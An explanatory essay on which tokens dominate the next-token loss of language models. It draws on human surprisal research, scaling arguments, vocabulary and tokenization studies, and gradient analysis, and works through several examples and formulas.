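# Which tokens the next-token objective rewards: evidence from human surprisal research

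## The next-token loss, surprisal and the question of rare tokens

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one. Today's chatbots and AI agents begin as such models. Developers first train them to predict each next token of an enormous body of text, and only later train them on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. The first stage has one objective, the next-token loss, which gives every token equal weight. Some tokens still add much more to the total than others, because tokens that are easy to predict add almost nothing. Knowing which tokens add the most would help explain what the training teaches, but people who have thought hard about the question disagree. Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, have spent more than two decades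 comparing the same loss, measured word by word, with the effort of human readers.

### The loss and its two parts

The loss on each token is its surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Surprisal is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, the usual choice in machine learning. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A token given probability one has a surprisal of zero, a token given one half has a surprisal of one bit, and a token given one quarter has a surprisal of two bits. Surprisal has no upper limit.

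The next-token loss is the average surprisal over the training text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T}\log \hat p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\right]$$

where the $x$'s are tokens, $\hat p$ is the model's probability, $T$ is the number of predictions in a sequence and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sequences. The factor $1/T$ is the equal counting. Nothing in the formula marks a token as important, rare or instructive.

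Suppose a text has three words, each a single token, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. Their surprisals are 0.15, 1 and 6.64 bits, which total 7.8 bits, so the loss is 2.6 bits per word. The last word accounts for 85% of the total and the first for only 2%. Raising the last word's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 would lower the total by 1 bit. Raising the middle word's probability to 1 would lower it by the same amount, and raising the first word's to 1 would lower it by only 0.15 bits.

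Surprising tokens account for most of the loss, but it doesn't follow that training mostly teaches a model to predict them, because some of the surprise is in the text itself. Writers can continue most passages in more than one way, as *Know Your Limits* (2025) points out, and even the most skilled reader can't foresee which way they will choose. The average surprisal that would remain for a perfect predictor is the entropy of the text. A real model's loss above that level is the excess loss, and better prediction can reduce only the excess.

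The split is exact. Take one context, and write $P(y)$ for the true probability that token $y$ follows and $Q(y)$ for the model's probability. The model's expected surprisal is then

$$-\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y) \;+\; \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Averaging over contexts gives the identity that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states for any model: expected loss = entropy + expected KL divergence.

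Suppose the next word in a certain kind of sentence is "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half. Even a perfect predictor has a loss of 1 bit on that word. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2 has a loss of 0.32 bits when the word is "tea" and 2.32 when it is "coffee". Its average loss is 1.32 bits, which is 0.32 more than the perfect predictor's. Similarly, if the word given a probability of 0.01 in the earlier example really does appear once in a hundred such contexts, a perfect predictor would also have a loss of 6.64 bits on it, and the model has nothing left to learn there.

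The total loss is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell how much of it is entropy. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted curves to the loss of increasingly large models and took the level where each curve flattens as an estimate of the entropy. This worked for images and video, but they reported that even the largest language models of the time gave no meaningful estimate. The entropy also depends on how much text the predictor can see, and Cagnetta and colleagues measured how fast it falls as the context grows. By their fits to the short-context part of the curve, each doubling of the context removes about a fifth of the remaining gap to the long-run limit in a collection of short stories, and about a sixth in Wikipedia articles. So a word that no model could learn to predict from ten words of context may be learnable from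 a thousand.

### Surprisal in human readers

Surprisal theory holds that a word's difficulty for a reader is proportional to its surprisal in context. Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed surprisal as a measure of word-by-word effort, and Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived the same formula from an account of how readers comprehend sentences. In this account, the reader always has a probability distribution over the possible structures of the whole sentence. Each new word rules out some structures, and the probabilities of the rest are divided by the probability of that word in context. If a word's difficulty is the size of this update, measured by KL divergence, then that difficulty equals the word's surprisal.

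Hale's main illustration was the garden-path sentence "the horse raced past the barn fell". Readers take "raced" for the main verb until "fell" forces them to reinterpret the sentence as being about a horse that someone raced past a barn. Under a small grammar with probabilities from a sample of parsed text, no word before "fell" has a surprisal above 1 bit, while "fell" has 5.9 bits. All the difficulty of this ordinary word comes from its position in the sentence.

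Levy concluded that two models that give the same word probabilities predict the same processing difficulties, even if they work differently inside. Later research depends on this conclusion, which lets researchers compare a neural language model's surprisals with human data without assuming that the model parses sentences as people do.

The human data are mostly reading times. In self-paced reading, a person presses a key to bring up each word, and the computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera follows the gaze, and a common measure is gaze duration, the time from when the eye first lands on a word until it first leaves it. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024), for instance, used recordings of 360 native English speakers reading *Guardian* articles. A word may consist of several tokens, so its surprisal is the sum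 of theirs. The analysis also has to account for a word's length and overall frequency, because both predict reading time beyond what surprisal predicts. Most such studies have found that reading time rises roughly linearly with surprisal.

Researchers can also ask people directly for predictions. In a cloze task, participants supply the missing or next word of a text, and a word's cloze probability is the share of them who give it. If 70 people in 100 complete "in the summer it is hot, and in the winter it is" with "cold", the cloze probability is 0.7 and the corresponding surprisal is about half a bit. The method is coarse. With a hundred participants, it cannot distinguish a word with a one-in-a-thousand chance from one with a one-in-a-million chance, because probably nobody will give either. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used a similar guessing game to put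 bounds on the entropy of English, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) observes that language models are essentially trained to succeed at this game.

### "The last bits are deepest"

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on OpenAI's GPT-3, Gwern Branwen argued that the last small reduction in loss is the most valuable. A predictor with no knowledge of text needs roughly 8 bits per character. Matching the frequencies of letters and spaces brings that to about 5, and learning which words exist and how to spell and punctuate them brings it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together, such as nautical terms in sea stories, brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense, and each further reduction of a tenth of a bit is harder to achieve than the one before. Gwern used an estimate of about 0.7 bits for people. He reasoned that the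 gap between a good model and that figure must come from everything the model still gets wrong, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts, whether a character is alive or dead, and what a dozen schemers around a dinner table want from each other.

The essay's best-known example compares "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream" with the same sentence containing "she". Any human reader would notice the difference. If two models differ only in that one picks "he" or "she" at random here and the other always picks "she", the first has a loss of one bit at the pronoun and the second has none. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is 0.014 bits per character, which matches Gwern's "barely <0.02". Learning letter frequencies reduces the loss by 3 bits per character, or 219 bits over the same sentence. Gwern estimated that avoiding errors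 that show up only over many sentences, such as a dead character who speaks again ten sentences later, reduces the loss by less than ten-thousandths of a bit per character.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) has since properly tested the lower rungs of the ladder. It followed models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters through training, using more than 1,400 checkpoints. At each checkpoint it measured how well three crude cues accounted for the model's word probabilities: the word's overall frequency, its frequency after the four words before it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. Overall frequency mattered most at first. At their peak, the three cues together explained between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model. Then the longer word sequences became more important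 and the fit fell, furthest in the largest models, though after the earliest steps it never went below half. This is the order that Gwern described. The study provides little evidence about the upper rungs, because the test words appeared in single sentences without the surrounding text, which leave little to reason about.

Gwern also acknowledged that actual training might not produce a model that takes account of logic, causes and motives, even if it is hard to deny that text reflects them and that a perfect predictor would have to take account of them. Gwern called the thesis "logically impeccable" but still compared it to a magic trick. Models might need more text than exists to learn the subtle signals "amidst all the noise and distractors". They might be too small to learn more than surface patterns, or have the wrong architecture. Or training might go on refining those patterns and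 storing facts indefinitely, since there is always a bit more to gain from both.

Gwern moved past these doubts because of GPT-3, which could pick up new tasks from a few examples in a way that its predecessor GPT-2 could not. Gwern estimated that the loss had about halved between the two, from 3.3 to 1.73, but that comparison mixes units. The 3.3 is in bits, while the 1.73 comes from a formula that Henighan and colleagues list in nats per token. In nats, the loss fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, which is only roughly a quarter because the two figures come from different test texts. If anything, the correction helps Gwern's case, because the same jump in ability came from a smaller drop in loss.

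Research on images offers some support too. Henighan and colleagues trained models to predict images piece by piece, then trained them further to name the object in the picture. Larger models kept improving at naming objects even at sizes where the prediction loss had nearly flattened out, and the researchers concluded that important information about meaning may lie in the "last few bits". Images differ from text, but the result shows that a small remaining loss can still be important.

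In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) drew a less hopeful conclusion from the same premises. The blogger granted that loss will keep falling with scale, that it could fall all the way to the entropy of text, and that a model which captured every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human abilities, but doubted that abilities would arrive fast enough along the way to matter. As an illustration, nostalgebraist supposed that most of the abilities people care about depend on "the very last tiny sliver of loss", a difference too small to distinguish from sampling noise on an ordinary test set. This hypothetical is meant to expose a gap in the argument, and the post contains no evidence that it is true. In the same post, nostalgebraist predicted that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that prediction has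 not held up.

The gap is still real. Gwern's argument gives an order in which things become worth learning and a reason to value the late ones, but it doesn't establish how a given reduction in loss translates into abilities. The average loss over all tokens is a poor place to look for that relationship. Suppose a pronoun like Janelle's comes up once in 10,000 tokens. A model that masters such pronouns might lower its average loss by only 0.0001 bits per token, too little to notice. Measured only on a thousand of those pronouns, the same improvement is one bit per pronoun, the difference between guessing at random between two options and being certain of the right one. Much of the dispute about the last small reductions in loss is about whether anyone can find the positions where such abilities matter.

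### Three meanings of "rare token"

The pronoun "she" is one of the most common words in English, yet Gwern uses it as an example of an improvement that comes late and with difficulty. Whether the next-token loss rewards a model for getting rare tokens right therefore depends on which of three things "rare" means, and the debate conflates them.

A "rare token" may mean a word that seldom occurs in the corpus as a whole. In "The okapi is so shy that visitors to the zoo hardly ever see the okapi," the first "okapi" incurs a high loss. The second incurs a low loss for any model that can look back a few words, though the word is just as rare. Gruteke Klein and colleagues measure frequency and surprisal separately, defining frequency as minus the log of a word's overall probability and surprisal as minus the log of its probability given the preceding text. How much of the loss falls on rare words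 therefore depends on how many there are and how many of them are predictable from context.

"Rare token" may also mean a high-surprisal token, one to which the model gave a low probability in its context. In "She locked the front door and dropped the keys into the soup," every word is common, but "soup" has high surprisal, like Hale's "fell". Tokens that are rare in this sense contribute more to the loss by definition, because a token's contribution is its surprisal. However, this sense of "rare" tells us the least about learning, since some of the loss can't be reduced by training. Each digit of a random telephone number adds 3.3 bits however good the model is, because the digits themselves have that much entropy.

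In the third sense, the word is common but its position is rare, because predicting it depends on an inference. "It was pouring. Anna gave Tom their only umbrella and walked home, and when she got in, her coat was wet." Both "wet" and "dry" are everyday words that fit the grammar. To give "wet" a clearly higher probability, a model has to represent that Anna no longer had the umbrella. The loss gives this position the same weight as any other, so such inferences may reduce the total loss over a corpus only slightly. At the position itself, however, the reduction is not discounted for rarity, and word frequencies alone cannot produce it.

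*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) collected passages from novels whose last word people could guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. For example, readers correctly guessed "coffee" as the last word of a passage in which a breakfast of buttered toast, fruit and cold water almost makes up for the lack of it. Only about one candidate passage in 25 qualified. This is not an estimate of how common such words are in ordinary text, because the researchers first removed every passage whose last word a simple language model found at all likely, and then required two people in a row to guess the exact word. About 85% of candidates failed at the first step, where one person who had read the whole passage could not name the word, and much of that must be due to entropy. More than 80% of the passages that survived contained the answer earlier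 in the text, so recalling the right word was often as important as inferring it.

Newer measurements use models in place of people. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) finds that 1.42% of tokens in long government reports are ones a reference model predicts well with the full document and much worse with only the nearest 4,096 tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) reports that doubling the context improved predictions for more than 40% of tokens in almost every setting, and worsened them for fewer. The results are consistent because the first paper counts only large gains and the second counts gains of any size. Distant text helps many tokens slightly and a few substantially. Neither figure counts inferences, since a model can need distant context just to repeat a name from fifty pages back, while the small inference about Anna's wet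 coat takes only two sentences of context.

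## Computing each word's share of the loss

The loss on a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, so anyone with a trained model can compute how much each word contributes. The text should be held out, meaning that the model never trained on it. The model processes the text once and gives a surprisal for every token. A word's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, as in reading-time studies, because the word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, if a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "okapi" into "ok", "ap" and "i", with surprisals of 9, 3 and 0.5 bits, the word's surprisal is 12.5 bits.

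The words then go into groups, by frequency or part of speech for example. The loss share of a group is its frequency times its mean loss, divided by the mean loss of the whole text:

$$\text{share}_g = \frac{n_g}{N}\cdot\frac{\bar\ell_g}{\mathcal L},\qquad \mathcal L=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bar\ell_g$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in the text, $n_g$ is the number in group $g$, and $\bar\ell_g$ is their mean surprisal. The formula also works for tokens. As a check, a group that makes up a third of the text and a third of the loss must be as hard to predict, on average, as the rest of the text.

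*Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports figures that suit a worked example. They give the mean loss of a 137-million-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, for four groups of tokens ranked by frequency. In another corpus used in the paper, the four groups are almost equal in size. If the same holds for FineWeb-Edu, each group makes up a quarter of the text:

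| Tokens | Share of text | Mean loss (nats) | Contribution (nats) | Loss share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest quarter | 25% | 4.592 | 1.148 | 37.2% |
| Second quarter | 25% | 3.647 | 0.912 | 29.6% |
| Third quarter | 25% | 2.677 | 0.669 | 21.7% |
| Commonest quarter | 25% | 1.421 | 0.355 | 11.5% |
| All tokens | 100% | 3.084 | 3.084 | 100% |

The rarest quarter of tokens accounts for more than three times as much of the loss as the most common quarter. In the corpus with known group sizes, the rarest quarter includes everything that occurs up to about once in 15,000 tokens, which is not very rare. In the same corpus, each type (distinct vocabulary entry) in the most common quarter makes up at least 0.4% of all tokens, so that quarter contains at most about 60 types.

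The same arithmetic can divide an improvement in the loss among words. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) writes the change in the average loss as the average of the changes at each position. Among the four groups, going from 137 to 395 million parameters lowers the loss by 0.51 nats in the rarest quarter and by 0.09 in the most common. The rarest quarter accounts for about 43% of the total improvement and the most common for less than 8%. These percentages are approximate because the paper keeps the groups fixed only between the models it compares directly, so the boundaries may differ a little between sizes.

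### The vocabulary-imbalance study

The best-known measurement of loss shares seems to show the opposite. In *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, Chung and Kim (2025) studied why models with larger vocabularies do better. They trained models on FineWeb-Edu with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens and tested them on separate text from the same source. The main model had 85 million parameters, not counting the embeddings (the vectors that represent each vocabulary entry). They summed the losses of each word's subwords to get its total loss, then compared the 2,500 most frequent words, which make up 74.4% of the corpus, with the 20,000 rarest.

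| Model | Vocabulary | Frequent words (nats) | Rarest words (nats) | All words (nats) | Frequent words' loss share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85M | 24K | 4.074 | 11.183 | 3.179 | about 75% |
| 85M | 196K | 3.977 | 13.399 | 3.136 | about 75% |
| 85M, more training text | 24K | 3.845 | 10.199 | 2.991 | 77.6% |
| 85M, more training text | 196K | 3.742 | 11.787 | 2.941 | 74.2% |
| 450M | 24K | 3.770 | 9.694 | 2.989 | 78.0% |
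| 450M | 196K | 3.675 | 12.762 | 2.888 | 73.6% |

In each pair, the larger vocabulary lowers the loss on frequent words, raises it sharply on the rarest, and lowers it overall. The smallest vocabulary already has a single token for more than 95% of the frequent words, so the added entries go to rarer ones. Much of the rise probably occurs because a rare word that the small vocabulary builds from familiar pieces can become a single token that the model has seen only a few times.

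The overall loss can still fall because the rarest words hardly ever occur. In the first pair, their loss rises by 2.2 nats while the overall loss falls by 0.043. These words would have to make up about 2% of the text for their rise to add 0.043 nats to the overall loss. *Leviathan* (2026), which tests a new way of representing input tokens, shows how small such groups are. In its test set, tokens that occurred 1 to 9 times in 100 million training tokens appeared 2,325 times, while those that occurred 10,000 to 100,000 times appeared 514,653 times. The new design lowered the loss on the rarest group by 1.65 nats per token in a 1.2-billion-parameter model. An improvement of 0.0075 nats per token on the common group would reduce the total loss by the same amount.

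Chung and Kim conclude that frequent words dominate the objective. Their numbers require careful interpretation, however, because the frequent words and the rarest words both have a higher mean loss than all words together. If the mean for frequent words were an average over occurrences, those words would contribute 0.744 × 4.074 = 3.03 nats to an overall loss of 3.179, which is 95% of the loss, not 75%. The other quarter of the text, including all the rare words, would have to average 0.58 nats, less than the loss from predicting a fair coin flip.

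Chung and Kim compute a mean loss for each word type by dividing the total loss on that word by its number of occurrences. The overall loss weights these means by frequency. The paper gives no such weights for the frequent group, and the figures make sense only if that group's mean is a plain average over 2,500 types, in which "the" counts no more than the word ranked 2,500th. Suppose a group contains 90 occurrences of "the" with a loss of 1 nat each and 10 of "carbon" with a loss of 6 nats each. The mean over types is 3.5 nats, but the mean over occurrences, which is the one the loss-share formula requires, is 1.5 nats.

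A mismatch of units, with the overall loss measured per token and the group means per word, probably doesn't explain the gap. Chung and Kim describe the averages as word-level, and their overall loss falls as the vocabulary grows. A per-token loss would normally rise, because a larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which are harder to predict. The definitions contain another slip, because they divide losses on the test text by word counts from the training data. Taken literally, this would make every mean several times too small.

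The loss shares don't depend on these means, but they conflict with the per-occurrence measurements in another way. If the frequent words make up 74.4% of the text and 75% of the loss, they average about 3.20 nats per occurrence, against 3.10 for all other words. For the 450M model with the small vocabulary, the figures would be 3.13 and 2.57. Frequent words would then be at least as hard to predict as the rest, whereas the per-occurrence measurements show they are easier. In the four-quarter table, the most common three quarters of tokens account for 63% of the loss. Counting words instead of tokens should lower that figure, because it adds together the losses on all the pieces of a rare word.

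*Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for measuring loss across many kinds of text, gives an even lower estimate. For a seven-billion-parameter model on a collection of web domains, about 5% of token types (also about 2,500, in a vocabulary of about 50,000) account for roughly half of the loss. *Paloma* also finds that frequent types have a lower mean loss than rare ones, but a higher total loss because they occur so often. Chung and Kim's definitions don't explain why their shares are higher. Together, the estimates suggest that the most common 2,500 or so words account for between half and three quarters of the loss, even though each occurrence is probably easier to predict than average.

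Chung and Kim also argue that larger models improve mainly on frequent words. From the one-billion-parameter Pythia model to the seven-billion-parameter one, mean loss fell from 3.01 to 2.55 nats on the 2,500 most common words of a web word list, but only from 4.99 to 4.93 on its 10,000 rarest. In the four-quarter figures, however, the largest gains are in the rarest quarter. Both results can be right, because "frequent" and "rare" mean different things in the two papers. Chung and Kim's 2,500 words extend well beyond "the" and "of", and the rarest quarter of occurrences consists largely of words much more common than those at the bottom of their list. The biggest gains may well be on words between the two extremes.

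There are two more reasons to be cautious about Chung and Kim's account of why large vocabularies help. First, they attribute the link between lower loss and better benchmark scores to the same 2,500 words making up 72–78% of the text in common benchmarks. Most English text has a similar proportion of common words, so this overlap can't show which improvements helped. Second, a larger vocabulary also adds parameters. When they narrowed a model with a 49,000-token vocabulary to about the size of the 24,000-token model, the larger vocabulary's advantage disappeared, with a loss of 3.563 nats compared with 3.179 for the 24,000-token model.

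### Tokens, words and bytes

Each word's share of the loss also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring pieces, but never across a space. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) lifted that restriction late in the process, so that phrases such as "by the way" can become single tokens. They trained two models with eight billion parameters and the same amount of computation, one with each tokenizer. Tokens averaged 4.46 bytes with BPE and 6.09 with SuperBPE (a byte is about one character of English).

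Longer tokens contain more information, so the researchers compared losses in bits per byte, the total surprisal divided by the length of the text in bytes. The models were almost equal, at 0.7465 for BPE and 0.7482 for SuperBPE. Per token, the losses were 3.3 and 4.6 bits, which would make SuperBPE look far worse. Yet the SuperBPE model averaged 43.8% on 30 benchmarks, compared with 39.8% for BPE, but it was significantly worse at predicting the last words of LAMBADA passages.

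The SuperBPE model had fewer tokens with very low loss and fewer with very high loss than the BPE model. It had fewer easy tokens because SuperBPE had merged many instances of "the", "of" and "to" into phrases, so these words appeared as separate tokens about a tenth as often. When Liu and colleagues left these three tokens out, the ranking reversed, and SuperBPE's loss was 0.02 bits per byte lower. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaving them out removes many more easy predictions from the BPE model's average than from SuperBPE's.

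The SuperBPE paper attributes the thinner tail of high losses to better prediction of difficult tokens, and suggests that this helps on benchmarks, where the scored tokens tend to be hard. But some of the thinning comes from dividing each token's loss by the average token length for its tokenizer. A name with a surprisal of 15 bits under both models would appear at 3.4 for BPE and at 2.5 for SuperBPE. The histogram alone can't separate this effect from better prediction.

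Smaller vocabularies give long, uncommon words a larger share of the loss at the start of training, because they split those words into more tokens. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power of Language Model Surprisal*, trained models with vocabularies from 256 to 128,000 tokens. A very fine tokenizer cuts "journey" into seven tokens and keeps "to" as one. Before training, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 256 tokens gives "to" a surprisal of 8 bits and "journey" 56. With 128,000 tokens and both words intact, each has about 17 bits. Training with the small vocabulary then has to reduce the extra surprisal of the longer words.

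Many tokenizers attach the space to the start of a word, which complicates adding token losses into word losses. The token " were" doesn't show that the word has ended, because it might continue as "werewolf". If one treats its probability as that of the whole word, the probabilities of all possible next words can add up to more than one. Oh and Schuler's correction counts the space after each word, instead of the one before, in that word's loss. This moves loss between neighbouring words but leaves the total over a passage essentially the same.

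*On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should choose the unit explicitly instead of defaulting to the tokenizer's units. It distinguishes the unit, which receives a probability, from the region of interest, a stretch of one or more units whose surprisals the researcher combines. Twelve short Wikipedia excerpts can be divided into 2,478 GPT-2 tokens, 2,095 words separated by spaces, 2,264 words under a standard linguistic scheme, or 13,226 characters. Average surprisal is therefore about 18% higher per space-separated word than per token, even though the model's predictions are the same.

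A word's share of the loss can also depend on how the text is divided into words. Splitting at spaces attaches a comma to the word before it, so the loss on "organizations," includes the loss on its comma, while the linguistic scheme usually counts the comma separately. In Kiegeland and colleagues' own experiment, whether surprisal helped predict the length of a reader's first fixation on a space-separated word depended on which word the space was assigned to.

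Some researchers regard tokenization as an implementation detail in studies of readers. It matters more in research on training, because the next-token loss averages over tokens. A rare word split into five tokens counts as five predictions, while a phrase merged into one token counts as one. Calculations of each share of the training loss should therefore use the model's own tokens, and comparisons with people should use words.

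### Function words and content words

Function words, such as "the", "of" and "because", give a sentence its grammatical structure, while nouns, verbs, adjectives and most adverbs are content words. Part-of-speech taggers label whole words, so dividing the loss between the two classes requires a rule for labeling tokens. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) gives each token the label that covers most of its characters.

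Content words are harder to predict than the average token. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) measures perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss in nats, and finds it substantially higher on content words than on all tokens in every model tested. Its content words are only those nouns, verbs and adjectives that fit in a single token, which leaves out many rare names and technical terms. In *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues found that, across five models, the writer's actual next token fell outside the model's ten most probable about 18% of the time. In a separate analysis of GPT-2, such tokens were disproportionately content words. A token outside the top ten has a probability of at most one in eleven, so its surprisal is at least about 3.5 bits.

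Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) noted in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* that English text contains slightly more content words than function words. If content words are also harder to predict on average, they must account for more than half of the loss, though some of that loss is entropy that no model could remove. Frequent words can also account for most of the loss, because the two groups overlap. English has only a few hundred function words, so most of Chung and Kim's 2,500 frequent words must be content words, such as "water" and "people".

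Frequency and context, rather than part of speech itself, may explain much of the gap between the two classes. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) finds that part of speech has only a small effect on how a token's surprisal develops once the analysis accounts for other predictors. In that analysis, nouns end up with lower surprisal than verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

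The two classes also depend on different amounts of context. Khandelwal and colleagues studied this in LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a text one word at a time. They gave a trained model less and less of the preceding text and measured how the loss changed for each class. The model needed only about the last 10 tokens to predict determiners such as "the" and "a", while more distant text also helped it predict nouns and verbs. Similarly, text more than 50 tokens back didn't help it predict words that occurred at least 800 times in the training set, but it needed over 200 tokens for less frequent words.

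Another test deleted words from the context. Removing all content words more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, or 0.5 nats per word, while removing the same number of words at random raised it by 17%. Removing the function words raised it by about 15%, roughly as much as a random deletion of the same size. The model had never trained on text with words deleted, so these figures overstate how much it relied on the missing words, but the random deletions provide a fair comparison.

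Current models show a related difference inside the network. Nearly all of them are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can extract a provisional prediction after each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that when the final prediction is a function word or punctuation mark, it becomes the top candidate in earlier layers than when it is a content word. At layer 10, the top candidate is almost twice as likely to match the final prediction in the first case.

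Larger models also seem to improve more on some content words than on text as a whole. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) reports that the largest models assigned certain nouns and adjectives over 2 bits less surprisal than the smallest did, a bigger drop than the average over all words. The researchers chose these words because the models predicted their reading times badly, so the figure may not hold for nouns and adjectives in general.

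## Separating learnable loss from noise

A loss share counts entropy and excess loss alike, but the two affect training differently. For each number in the model, the gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if that number increased, and training moves the number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Two tokens with the same loss can have very different effects once their gradients add up over many examples.

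### The gradient at the output

For every entry $v$ in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score $z_v$, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $Q(v)=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. If the next token is in fact $y$, the loss in nats is

$$\ell=-\log Q(y)=-z_y+\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

To find the gradient, differentiate with respect to one score. The first term gives −1 if $v$ is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. The second gives $e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is $Q(v)$ again. So, as *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives,

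$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v}=Q(v)-\mathbf 1[v=y]$$

The last term is the one-hot target, which is 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others. A training step therefore raises the actual token's score in proportion to one minus its predicted probability, and lowers each other token's score in proportion to that other token's predicted probability.

If a text records the tosses of a fair coin and the model gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 0.5 each, every toss has a loss of 1 bit. When the coin lands heads, the gradient is −0.5 on the score for "heads" and +0.5 on the score for "tails". When it lands tails, the signs reverse. Each toss therefore changes the scores, but the average gradient is zero.

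Suppose the model gives "wet" and "dry" 0.5 each in contexts like the one about Anna's umbrella, where the next word is always "wet". The loss is again 1 bit, but the gradient on "wet" is −0.5 every time. If the scores stayed fixed, the gradients on "wet" from a hundred such examples would add up to −50, while the gradients on "heads" from a hundred coin tosses would usually add up to between −10 and 10. In real training, the probability of "wet" rises until its loss and gradient almost vanish, while each coin toss still produces a loss of 1 bit and a gradient of the same size as at the start.

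Most words fall between the coin and "wet". If $P(v)$ is the true probability of token $v$ in a context, the average gradient on its score is $Q(v)-P(v)$. The model that gave "tea" 0.8 when its true probability was 0.5 gets an average gradient of +0.3 on "tea", so training lowers that score until the two probabilities match. The average gradient is zero exactly when the excess loss is zero, however much entropy remains.

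Unlike surprisal, the gradient is also bounded. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 6.6 bits and a gradient of −0.99 on its score. At a probability of 0.0001, the loss doubles to 13.3 bits, but the gradient's magnitude grows by only 1%. Loss shares therefore overstate how strongly the most surprising tokens affect the scores, even before any gradients cancel.

In a real network, the gradients from heads and tails may not cancel completely. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) gives the gradient for each vocabulary entry's output weights as a sum over all positions. Each term is the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the context, multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the target. Heads and tails therefore cancel if their contexts have similar hidden states, but if every toss has a distinctive context, the model can memorize the outcomes.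 Such contexts may be common. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), most tokens can be expected to appear at least once in a context that has only one continuation in the training set. If a context occurs only once, there is no way to tell from the data whether its continuation was random or certain. A random telephone number is noise the first time it appears in training, but it becomes learnable if a thousand web pages repeat it.

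Gradients can also cancel when there is still something to learn. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that gradients from different examples become systematically opposed during training, so progress on some examples undoes progress on others and the overall loss falls more slowly. This slowdown is smaller in larger models, so at least some of the loss that remains because of it is learnable.

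### Learning at earlier positions

The gradient flows backward from the prediction through the network, including through attention, which lets a transformer's computation at one position use what it computed at earlier positions. In the umbrella story, the loss on "wet" can therefore train the model to record, at the word "umbrella", that Tom now has it. That record hardly helps to predict the next word, "and".

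Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, made this explicit. A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position, but they labelled the copy used at position $i$ as $\theta_i$ to keep track of it. If $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and $n$ is the number of positions, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

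The terms with $j=i$ train the computation at position $i$ to predict the next token, while the terms with $j>i$ train it to help with predictions at later positions.

Participants in an online forum have disagreed about what this means. One argued that a model trained on next tokens is optimized only to predict them, since all the gradients start from next-token losses. On this view, the model computes things about later text only because doing so lowers some next-token loss. Another replied that the layers below the final one aren't optimized for any single next token. A name might come up again pages later, so training should favor storing it in a form that any later position can use. This participant argued that the immediate next token matters most at each position only because earlier positions have seen less of the text and later ones no longer need to predict that token.

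The double sum is compatible with both views because every term is the gradient of a next-token loss, but many terms train computation at a different position from that loss. Experiments are needed to determine how much computation serves only later positions.

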